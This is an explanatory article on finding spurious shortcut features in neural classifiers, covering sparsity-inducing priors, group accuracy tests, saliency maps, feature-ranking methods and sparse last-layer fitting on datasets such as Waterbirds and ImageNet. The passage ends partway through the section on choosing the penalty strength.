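# Identifying Spurious Shortcut Features in Neural Classifiers with Sparsity-Inducing Priors

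## Shortcut features and sparsity-inducing priors

A neural classifier is a network that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels but doesn't constrain how it reaches them, so a network can score well by using something that merely accompanies the label in the training data. People who build classifiers want to find and remove such dependences. One family of methods for doing so, taken from statistics, involves fitting the model under a prior that favours coefficients of zero, then examining the few features with nonzero coefficients.

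A common test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite bird photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds have land backgrounds. The 4,795 training images divide by label and background as follows.

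| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, whose smallest group is waterbirds on land. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four group sizes with the labels swapped.

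The background here is a *shortcut feature*, which means that it predicts the label in the training data, but its link to the label breaks under relevant changes of data, such as photos of ducks in a forest. Many papers call this a *spurious feature*. The bird's shape and plumage are *core features*, whose link to the label should hold wherever people use the classifier. A *group* is a set of images that share a label and a shortcut value, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the group where the classifier is least accurate.

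These definitions depend on a judgement about future use. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) adopts a definition with the same qualifier, "relevant distribution shifts", so somebody has to decide which shifts are relevant. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice of intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder".

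### Why ordinary accuracy hides the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which they set aside at random before training, so the shortcut predicts the label about as well there as in the training data. In data with the Waterbirds proportions, a rule based only on the background would be right 95% of the time but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

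In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task using shape, location or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. Tests on similar pictures can't show which of these it uses. It had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Their survey also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital's pneumonia rate.

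Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the test set so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups properly. To report average accuracy, they weighted the group results by the training proportions. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it labelled every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. A group that makes up 1.2% of the data can have a 40% error rate and lower the average by less than half a point. Kirichenko and colleagues, with the same architecture and ordinary training, got 98.1% on average and 74.9% in the worst group. The two results differ by less than one point on average but by about fifteen points in the worst group, so average accuracy is almost useless for detecting poor performance on a rare group.

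### The feature extractor and the last layer

Worst-group accuracy can show that a classifier depends on the background, provided that somebody has labelled the backgrounds. It gives no hint of where in the network the dependence sits. Here it helps that the last step of most deep classifiers is linear. For class k and image x,

score_k(x) = a_k + b_k1·h_1(x) + … + b_kd·h_d(x).

The *feature extractor* is everything before the *last layer*. It turns the image into a vector of d numbers, the *deep features* h_1 to h_d. For each class, the last layer multiplies each deep feature by a coefficient and sums the results into a score. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

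*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) builds a debugging method on this split between the feature extractor and the last layer. The last layer is a linear model, however complex the extractor is. If the coefficient b_kj is zero, deep feature j contributes nothing to the score of class k, so the coefficients partly show which features the classifier uses. But a ResNet-50 has 2,048 deep features, so on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, its last layer has about two million coefficients. Ordinary training leaves that layer dense, with too many non-zero coefficients for anyone to read.

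The question is only partly about coefficients, because each deep feature is itself a complicated function of the whole image. One coordinate may respond to water, another to beaks, and a third to a mixture of the two. The coefficient on that mixture can't weight water and beaks separately. The extractor might also not compute the core feature at all, in which case no choice of coefficients would help.

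On Waterbirds, the feature extractor learned the birds nearly as well as it could have, even when the background predicted the label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on their own versions of the data, starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights, and then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% match between bird and background reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the composite images and 93.7% on the grey ones. With a 100% match in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues attributed the poor accuracy on composite images to "the weights assigned to these features", and they could correct much of the problem by retraining only the last layer on balanced data.

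Another of their experiments shows a limit to this result. They stacked a handwritten digit, as the shortcut, on top of a photograph of a car or truck, as the core feature. When the simpler digit predicted the label perfectly, they could no longer recover the core feature from the network with high accuracy. A method that works only on the last layer therefore needs a feature extractor that has already learned the core feature.

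### From a prior to a penalty

Suppose, then, that the deep features are fixed and the task is to choose the coefficients b_1, …, b_d for one class. A Bayesian starts with a prior p(b), which states how plausible each set of coefficients is before any data come in, and multiplies it by the likelihood:

p(b | data) ∝ p(data | b) · p(b).

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the prior treats the coefficients as independent,

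−log p(b | data) = −log p(data | b) − Σ_j log p(b_j) + constant.

The term −log p(data | b) is the usual training loss, which measures how badly the model fits. All that remains is to put in a prior. The Laplace prior, in the form that Park and Casella use in their work on the Bayesian lasso, has density (λ/2)·exp(−λ|b_j|), so

−log p(b_j) = λ|b_j| + constant.

A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ gives

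−log p(b_j) = (λ/2)·b_j² + constant.

The *MAP estimate*, the most probable set of coefficients, minimises the loss plus λ Σ|b_j| (the L1 penalty) under a Laplace prior, and the loss plus (λ/2) Σ b_j² (the ridge or L2 penalty) under a Gaussian prior. A larger λ concentrates the prior nearer zero and strengthens the penalty. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced L1-penalised linear regression, now known as the lasso, and pointed out this Bayesian interpretation. The Laplace density has more of its mass close to zero and in the tails than a Gaussian does, which fits the lasso's tendency to return coefficients that are either large or exactly zero.

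Neural network researchers had the idea at about the same time. Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, argued for the Laplace form from symmetry. Flipping the signs of the weights around a hidden unit can leave the network's function unchanged, so the prior should depend only on the size of a weight. If only the average size is known, the principle of maximum entropy (assume as little else as possible) gives an exponential distribution over sizes, and hence a Laplace prior on the signed weight. The argument is reasonable, but it gives no basis for deciding which features to trust.

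The University of Edinburgh course notes *Sparsity and L1 regularization* point out that a Laplace prior gives zero probability to any coefficient being exactly zero. The exact zeros appear in the MAP estimate, a single point, so "sparse" describes that estimate rather than the belief the prior expresses.

### Why L1 gives exact zeros

The case of a single coefficient shows where the zeros come from. Let b̂ be the unpenalised least-squares coefficient of one standardised feature. Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*, reduce the lasso problem to minimising

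½(b − b̂)² + λ|b|.

For b > 0 the derivative is b − b̂ + λ, which vanishes at b = b̂ − λ. That solution is valid only if b̂ is larger than λ. The negative side mirrors it, and when |b̂| ≤ λ neither side has a solution and the minimum sits at zero. In one line,

b = sign(b̂) · max(|b̂| − λ, 0).

Statisticians call this *soft-thresholding*: move the coefficient towards zero by λ, and stop at zero. With the L2 penalty (λ/2)·b² the same calculation gives b = b̂/(1 + λ), a proportional shrinkage. For λ = 0.5 the two rules compare like this:

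| Unpenalised b̂ | L1 result | L2 result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |

No finite λ would bring the last L2 entry to zero; even λ = 100 leaves about 0.003. L1 can set a coefficient to exactly zero here and L2 can't because the penalties have different slopes at zero. When b̂ = 0.3, raising b from 0 to 0.1 reduces the misfit by 0.025. The L1 penalty rises by 0.05, which outweighs that reduction, so the coefficient stays at zero. The L2 penalty rises by only 0.0025, so the coefficient leaves zero.

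The same principle holds with many features, but the features now interact. Friedman and colleagues solve the full lasso by cycling through the coefficients and soft-thresholding each one, where b̂ is now the coefficient that the feature would get if it had to explain only what the other features leave unexplained. Whether a feature keeps a non-zero coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the model. Williams gives the matching condition for a general loss, including classification losses. At the minimum, every non-zero coefficient has a loss gradient of size exactly λ, and a coefficient stays at zero when its gradient is smaller than that.

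The penalty also depends on the scale of each feature. If a feature's units make its values ten times larger, it needs a coefficient ten times smaller to have the same effect on the score, so it incurs a tenth of the penalty. Wong and colleagues therefore standardise the deep features before fitting.

### Where the prior can go

The last layer is only one place for such a prior. Researchers have used sparsity in at least four:

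- **Input weights.** The set of input variables becomes sparse. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) penalises all the first-layer weights that leave an input as one group, so that they reach zero together and the input drops out. *LassoNet* (2019) lets an input into the hidden layers only while its direct connection to the output is active.
- **Last-layer weights.** The set of deep features that feed each class score becomes sparse. Wong and colleagues do this with an elastic net, a penalty that mixes L1 and L2.
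- **All weights.** The connections inside the network become sparse. Williams put a Laplace prior on the network's internal weights; *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead limits the number of non-zero weights directly (an L0 constraint).
- **Activations of an autoencoder.** The set of units active on any one input becomes sparse. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the classifier's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the L1 penalty as one way to train it and a rule that keeps only the k largest activations as another.

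Where to apply the sparsity prior depends on where the shortcut is likely to appear as a separate variable. Sparsity over inputs suits a table of patient records, where a column might hold the hospital's name. It does little for Waterbirds, where the same pixel can show feathers in one photograph and water in another. A network can also reduce the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking its first-layer weights and scaling up the later layers to compensate, as *GRIP2* (2026) describes. GRIP2 therefore keeps an L2 penalty on the later layers.

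Making all of a network's weights sparse simplifies its internal circuits, but requires training the model from scratch. At equal loss, the circuits that perform particular tasks are roughly 16 times smaller in weight-sparse transformers than in dense ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters remains difficult. A sparse autoencoder works on an existing classifier, but by itself it only describes the classifier and doesn't change its predictions.

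### The hope and the difficulty

A sparse fit is meant to leave only a few features. It may drop the shortcut, and if it doesn't, a person inspecting thirty features instead of two thousand has a fair chance of noticing it. Wong and colleagues aim mainly to make inspection easier, using sparse last layers to expose spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues want the shortcut removed, and add an L1 penalty when they refit the last layer so that the model can "drop irrelevant features". However, they refit on balanced data, where the background is in fact irrelevant to the label.

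On the original training data, an L1 penalty does not distinguish shortcut features from legitimate ones. The L1 objective adds a measure of fit to a sum of coefficient sizes, and neither term depends on whether a feature is legitimate. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, that the labels are +1 and −1, and that the loss is half the average squared error. A deep feature that detects the background and matches the label in 95% of images has an unpenalised coefficient of 0.9 when fitted alone. One that detects the bird slightly unreliably, and matches the label in 90% of images, has a coefficient of 0.8. At λ = 0.85, the L1 fit keeps the background feature and sets the bird feature's coefficient to exactly zero.

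A stronger penalty is not automatically safer, either. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty on their Waterbirds network from 0.0001 to 1.0, average test accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every training image, and its errors fell on the rare ones, which carry the least weight in an average loss. This was an L2 penalty on the whole network, so the result does not predict what an L1 penalty on the last layer will do, but both penalties are traded off against the average loss.

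Correlation between the features makes the problem worse. Hong and colleagues point out that when a shortcut and a causal feature carry identical information, an L1 fit can put the whole coefficient on either one with the same objective value.

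## Detecting which features a classifier relies on

The easiest tests for a shortcut require the developer to suspect a particular feature already. For example, a developer who suspects the background can compare groups of images, or edit the background and see how the scores change. Without a particular feature to test, the developer has to search the network's internal features, which takes more work and gives less certain answers.

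### Comparing accuracy across groups

If the suspected shortcut is labelled, the natural test is to compare accuracy on examples of the same class with and without it. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on the unusual background. Their test set shows the same birds on land and on water, so any difference in accuracy within a class comes from the background.

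| Training birds on the unusual background | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

The top row shows why the comparison has to be made within a class. In that row, the background carries no information about the label, yet accuracy is about 14 points lower for waterbirds than for landbirds. Anyone who compared waterbirds on land with landbirds on land would wrongly attribute this gap to the background.

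Besides labels, the test needs enough images in the rare group. With 56 images and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 6.5 percentage points, so a modest gap could be noise. In ordinary photographs, birds on unusual backgrounds may also differ in species, pose or distance from the camera, and any of these could explain a gap.

Sometimes a dataset contains no examples of the rare group. In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches appear in nearly half of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. Le and colleagues had to create the missing group by inserting patches into malignant test images. ResNet-18 correctly classified 57% of malignant images without patches and 37% of those with patches.

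### Editing the input

Inserting a patch is already a different kind of test, because it changes the suspected cue and leaves the rest of the image alone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn it into a *spurious score*. They take images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to class j, add the cue, and count how many the model now assigns to class j:

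spurious score = P(prediction with cue = j | prediction without cue ≠ j).

In the experiments, a model counted as dependent on a cue if its score for that cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

This score counts only changes in the predicted class, so a cue that raises the probability of class j from 0.05 to 0.45 may leave the score at zero. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a more sensitive measure, the share of test images whose probability for the target class rises by more than a chosen threshold. By that measure, networks learned an artificial pattern from as few as one to three training examples. A group comparison would not find such a dependence in the original data, because the group would have at most three members.

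Editing an image can make it unlike anything in the network's training data. Removing a cue is usually harder than adding one because something has to replace the missing pixels. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that masking exactly the object leaves its shape visible, while masking a box around it can hide a large part of the image. The classifier's score may then change because the image looks unusual rather than because the cue is gone. An edit of the same size elsewhere in the image gives a rough baseline for this effect.

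Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment*, automate the image editing. Suppose one classifier detects water and another detects waterbirds. Their method alters an image until the water classifier's output changes, then runs the bird classifier on the altered image. If the bird classifier's output also changes, it responds to something the edit changed. Repeating this over many images measures how closely the two classifiers' responses are related. To check the method, they built classifiers with a known shortcut by adding one classifier to another, and the measure detected the dependence they had added.

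In the paper's 2023 preprint, some attributes that were correlated in the data did not produce linked responses, while some uncorrelated attributes did. Correlations in the training set can therefore suggest possible shortcuts, but they can't confirm that the classifier uses them. Counterfactual alignment still needs a classifier for each suspected attribute, and if one edit changes two attributes at once, the linked response doesn't show which of them mattered.

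### Ranking internal features for people to inspect

When no particular shortcut is suspected, the deep features can serve as a list of candidates. Feature j adds b_kj·h_j(x) to the score of class k, so averaging that product over the images of the class ranks the features by influence. People then look at the top few and decide what each one detects. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) gives a good reason not to select the features most closely associated with the classifier's mistakes instead. A classifier could use a shortcut to classify every available image correctly, and the shortcut would then have no association with mistakes.

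Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, applied the influence ranking to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning one trained to resist small deliberate changes to the pixels, because such networks give heatmaps that are easier to read. For each of the top five features in a class, annotators saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the active regions, and copies of the images altered to strengthen the feature. The annotators marked 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, such as rippling water for otters. These 630 pairs were spread over 357 classes.

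Wang and colleagues then checked whether other models depended on the same cues. They ranked each class's validation images by how strongly the spurious features were active and compared accuracy on the top ten and the bottom ten. All 89 models did worse on the images with weak cues, with accuracy 10 to 30% lower. The accuracy gaps per class were also correlated across models, at 0.69 on average, so spurious features suspected in one network are worth testing in another.

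This is a group comparison that uses the network's own features instead of human labels, and it has the same problem with confounding. Photographs of otters on land might be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to water. The accuracy gap can also be negative, as it was in 15.7% of the classes. For the class "car wheel", the spurious cue is the body of the car, and accuracy was 54.2% lower on images that showed it prominently, because a car body is stronger evidence for one of the car classes. A developer who looked only for positive gaps would miss this case, which is one of the worst.

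Averages can also hide a cue that appears in a minority of images. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look at variation within a class, using what they call class-wise neural PCA. For an image x, let ψ(x) be the vector whose entries are the contributions b_kj·h_j(x), and let ψ̄ be its mean over the training images of class k. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions v_1, v_2, … along which ψ(x) varies most. The class score then splits into

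score_k(x) = constant + Σ_l α_l(x), where α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) · ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, v_l⟩.

Each α_l is the contribution of one component, and a component may combine many deep features. In the hummingbird class, 15% of the training images show a bird feeder. One of the top five components revealed the feeder, but none of the five deep features with the largest average influence in the same network did.

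To choose which components people should inspect, Neuhaus and colleagues take the 128 with the most variance and, for each one, alter a plain grey image to maximise α_l. They keep the ten components whose images the network assigns to the class with the most confidence. If an image looks like a feeder with no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the class. A person needed about 45 seconds to inspect each class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

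They then tested the findings on real photographs. Their Spurious ImageNet dataset has 75 photographs for each of 100 features, each showing the feature without the class object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. They measured how often the classifier gives a higher class probability to a genuine image of the class than to one of these photographs. A classifier that ignored the feature should score close to 1.

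| Model | Training data | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k first, then the 1,000 classes | 0.917 |

These numbers show that the dependence occurs in real images and in networks other than the one used for the search. They are less reliable for ranking models, because the dataset includes only photographs that at least two of four particular classifiers had already assigned to the wrong class. This selection exaggerates how often a feeder causes a misclassification and favours models that differ from those four.

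Both procedures depend on people recognising what a feature detects, which they can do only if the feature is clean enough. A sparse last layer would leave fewer features to inspect, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to produce cleaner ones.

Le and colleagues propose a measure that replaces the human inspection with a mask of the shortcut region. Their *neuron spurious score* takes one deep feature, computes a heatmap of the image regions that activate it, and keeps the hottest part. For feature i and N images,

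s_i = (1/N) Σ_j (hot area inside the shortcut region of image j) / (total hot area in image j).

A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the hot area lies on the shortcut. Somebody has to draw the mask, so the score can't be used to find an unknown shortcut. It can suggest which parts of the network represent a known one, but the results are mixed. In the ISIC network, setting the last-layer coefficients of all features scoring above 0.7 to zero raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches by only three percentage points, from 37% to 40%. A low score also doesn't rule out reliance on the shortcut. A vision transformer, which mixes information from across the whole image, had an average score of just 0.23 on the same data, although its worst-group accuracy was 16%.

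### Searching without group labels

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, dispense with both the group labels and the human inspection. Their idea is that if a landbird and a waterbird both get the prediction "waterbird", the two images may share something that the classifier wrongly treats as evidence for waterbirds. For each class, the method collects held-out images that the classifier correctly assigned to it and images that it wrongly assigned to it. It then learns a matrix A with K columns, where K is small, and projects each vector of deep features h onto the space that those columns span:

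s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀh.

The method trains A so that the last layer makes the same prediction from the projected vector s as the classifier made from the original vector h, with a penalty that keeps s close to h. The projected vectors are the suspected shortcuts. The method then retrains the last layer to do well on the original vectors and badly on the projected ones.

On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays where race and sex act as shortcuts, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% with ordinary training to 75.0%. Retraining the last layer with class labels alone, on the same half of the validation data, gave 72.7%. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% with ordinary training to 83.4%, while retraining the last layer with class labels alone gave 72.2%.

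This method works well for mitigating shortcuts, but it is weaker at detecting them than readers might infer from its accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned matrix A with a random one, worst-group accuracy still improved over training without the shortcut term, so better accuracy is poor evidence that the method found the shortcut. The training set for A also includes correctly classified images, so features of the waterbirds themselves can end up in the same space as features of the water. The output is an unlabeled K-dimensional space, which a person would still have to interpret.

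The method also needs images that the network misclassifies. When Zheng and colleagues built the probe set from the Waterbirds training images, most of which the network already classified correctly, the method produced little improvement.

### Can saliency maps reveal an unknown shortcut?

Many developers would start with a saliency map, a simpler tool that marks the pixels that most affect a prediction. If the map for a chest X-ray highlights a hospital tag, it seems obvious that the classifier relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reveal the tag when nobody knows about it in advance.

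Researchers added three cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They used a spurious score to confirm which models depended on a cue. For hand X-rays containing the tag, saliency maps from the dependent models matched a map of the tag fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background.

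The saliency maps also gave false alarms. When normal models processed hand X-rays with a tag, the similarity between their saliency maps and the tag map was between 0.46 and 0.61, even though those models did not use the tag. A bright tag in a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the tag, unless the same map from a normal model looks different.

When the image contained no tag, the map could not highlight one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of dependent and normal models on such images and concluded that a user would not notice the defect. Their results are less clear-cut. For three of the four saliency methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they classify as weak. The maps did differ, but not in a way that would point a person to the missing tag.

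In a user study, 200 people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who were not warned about possible shortcuts, those who saw saliency maps gave the model that relied on a shortcut a median of 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. The maps had some effect, but did not lead people to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those who used a concept-based method, which tests for a cue that the user names, rejected the model, giving it a median of 2.

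Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures were at fault. In a simulation, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, and ideal heatmaps scored 1.000. They instead trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model it came from depended on a cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that depended on it and 100 that did not, all on simple shapes, and held back 30 of each for testing. Given heatmaps, the second classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

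So the maps contain information about the shortcut, but Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see it. Their classifier doesn't solve the practical problem either, because they trained it on 70 models with the same cue it was meant to detect, and a developer who could supply those models would already know the shortcut.

Saliency maps have nonetheless exposed real shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly found hidden failures in accurate models. One method it covers, SpRAy, clusters the maps of many images so that a person can see recurring patterns. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how radiologists inspected maps for lung images to judge whether a model was using side markers, arrows and image borders.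 The radiologists knew that arrows aren't symptoms, and the images contained arrows. These successes are compatible with the results of Adebayo and colleagues. They suggest using saliency maps to check for a suspected cue in images that contain it.

### Which features to suspect first

Most of these tests require a candidate feature, so it helps to know which features a network is likely to prefer. That depends partly on *predictivity*, the probability that a feature alone gives the right label, and partly on *availability*, how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

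Their synthetic data had two hidden features, a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more predictive. They multiplied each feature by a scale factor and mixed both into a 100-dimensional input, where a larger factor made a feature more available. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, which should use the shortcut somewhat because it carries information. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. Networks still relied too much on the shortcut when it was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the scale. Deeper networks were more biased towards the available feature. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create the bias.

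The same happened with images when Hermann and colleagues used the colours of a circle and a square to predict the label. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less reliable. Backgrounds and textures cover much of a photograph, which may be why they are common shortcuts. Standardising the deep features before an L1 fit removes differences of scale in the last layer, but the extractor has already learned some features better than others.

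LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a network that trains all its weights. Inputs are vectors of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is

y = −x₁x₂,

so it depends on whether the first two entries differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR, function). Neither entry predicts the label on its own. The third entry is the shortcut, and equals y with probability 1 − λ. A network with one hidden layer learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples.

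Early in training, the weights on x₃ grow exponentially because x₃ is the only entry that correlates with the label by itself. The network soon classifies the majority examples, where x₃ agrees with y, with a large margin. Examples with a large margin contribute little to the gradient of the logistic loss, so learning slows before the network has learned the XOR rule. At the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. This happens even when the network has about as many training examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

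The full theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the minority's share of the data must approach zero as d grows. Waterbirds doesn't meet this condition because its minority share is fixed at 5%, but the shortcut's early growth doesn't depend on the condition. For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network keeps the shortcut and eventually learns XOR as well, in a separate set of hidden units. That would fit the Waterbirds networks, whose extractors learned to recognize the birds despite the backgrounds.

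A 2026 study of text classifiers tried to put the preference on a numerical scale. It took 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and lying or truthful. Each contest made two features coincide in training, for example with Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other, and then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code. Across 1,326 contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, one number per feature was enough to predict most outcomes:

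preference for A over B ≈ strength(A) − strength(B),

where the preference is the average log-odds in favour of A on the two test combinations. For pairs left out when estimating the strengths, the formula picked the right winner in 92.4% of cases when the whole model was fine-tuned and 96.5% for probes, which are linear classifiers on the model's internal activations. Language and "leetspeak" spelling were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, which is bad news for anyone who trains a probe to detect lying on data where the lies also differ in style.

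For probes there is a simple explanation. Let m be the average activation, let u be the shift towards Spanish and v the shift towards code, with opposite shifts for English and prose. The training classes then have means m + u + v and m − u − v, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly along their difference, u + v. Spanish prose has mean m + u − v, so relative to m its score is

(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

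The probe relies on language rather than code if language changes the activations more. The apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are relatively unbiased comes from a difference in the training data. In their data, the two features sometimes predicted different labels, so the examples contained information about how much weight each feature should get. Spanish and code always predicted the same label in training, so which one the probe used depended on the regularisation and the geometry of the activations.

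An automated system did most of the study's coding, and there was no detailed code review. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall story. The main worry is the pipeline of language models that wrote and labelled the passages. Strengths on the scale also agreed only moderately between probes and fine-tuning, and when two features were nearly tied, about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave the same answer to almost every input. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature won. The exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight, but the general advice to suspect features that are simple, large, or spread across the whole input agrees with the other two results.

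### Present, used and illegitimate

A feature is *present* if someone can recover it from the deep features, *used* if changing it changes the classifier's output, and *illegitimate* if it is a shortcut rather than a core feature. These properties are easy to confuse. Le and colleagues refitted the last layer of their ISIC network on balanced data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71% and set 80% of the coefficients to zero. But the average neuron spurious score of the features still in use only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. Features that responded to the patch remained, some with non-zero coefficients, but the refitted layer depended on the patch much less.

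We can tell whether a classifier uses a feature from the classifier alone, by editing inputs or adding up contributions to a score. Showing that a feature is present requires outside labels and usually a second model, such as a probe, and the probe's success doesn't show that the classifier needs the feature. Whether the feature is a legitimate basis for a prediction depends on what people know about the class, which can't be determined from the network. For example, Wang and colleagues inspected a network in which one deep feature detects flowers and is important to the scores of both "daisy" and "monarch butterfly". Annotators marked it as core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

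## Fitting and reading a sparse last layer

A developer who ranks deep features by influence looks at the top five or ten of 2,048 and has to hope that the rest matter little. Wong and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the classifier. They keep the feature extractor, discard the last layer, and fit a new one in which most coefficients are zero, so that a person can inspect every feature a class uses. Their procedure has six steps:

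1. Freeze the feature extractor and compute the deep features of every training example.
2. Standardise each deep feature to mean zero and variance one.
3. Fit a series of last layers with an elastic-net penalty, starting from one that uses no features and ending with one that is nearly dense.
4. Choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data is within five points of the best.
5. Work out what each surviving feature responds to.
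6. If a feature looks like a shortcut, add or remove the cue in real inputs and see whether the prediction changes.

### The objective and the choice of λ

For one class, with a numerical target y_i for each of N training examples, the fit minimises

(1/2N) Σ_i (y_i − a − Σ_j b_j·h_j(x_i))² + λ·[α Σ_j |b_j| + ½(1 − α) Σ_j b_j²].

The first term measures the misfit, and for classification a logistic loss replaces it. The bracketed term is the elastic net penalty, where α = 1 gives the lasso and α = 0 gives ridge. Because the extractor is frozen, the problem is convex and has no poor local minima. Freezing the extractor also means that the old and new layers use the same features and differ only in their coefficients.

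For a single standardised feature with unpenalised coefficient b̂, the solution is

b = sign(b̂) · max(|b̂| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α)),

which is soft-thresholding followed by a proportional shrinkage. Wong and colleagues used α = 0.99 in their timing experiments. At λ = 0.5, that turns coefficients of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3 into 1.50, 0.30 and 0, almost exactly what the lasso gives. The small L2 part guarantees a unique solution and makes highly correlated features enter the model together.

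The solver starts at the smallest λ that keeps every coefficient at zero. A coefficient leaves zero only when its loss gradient is larger than λα, so that starting value is

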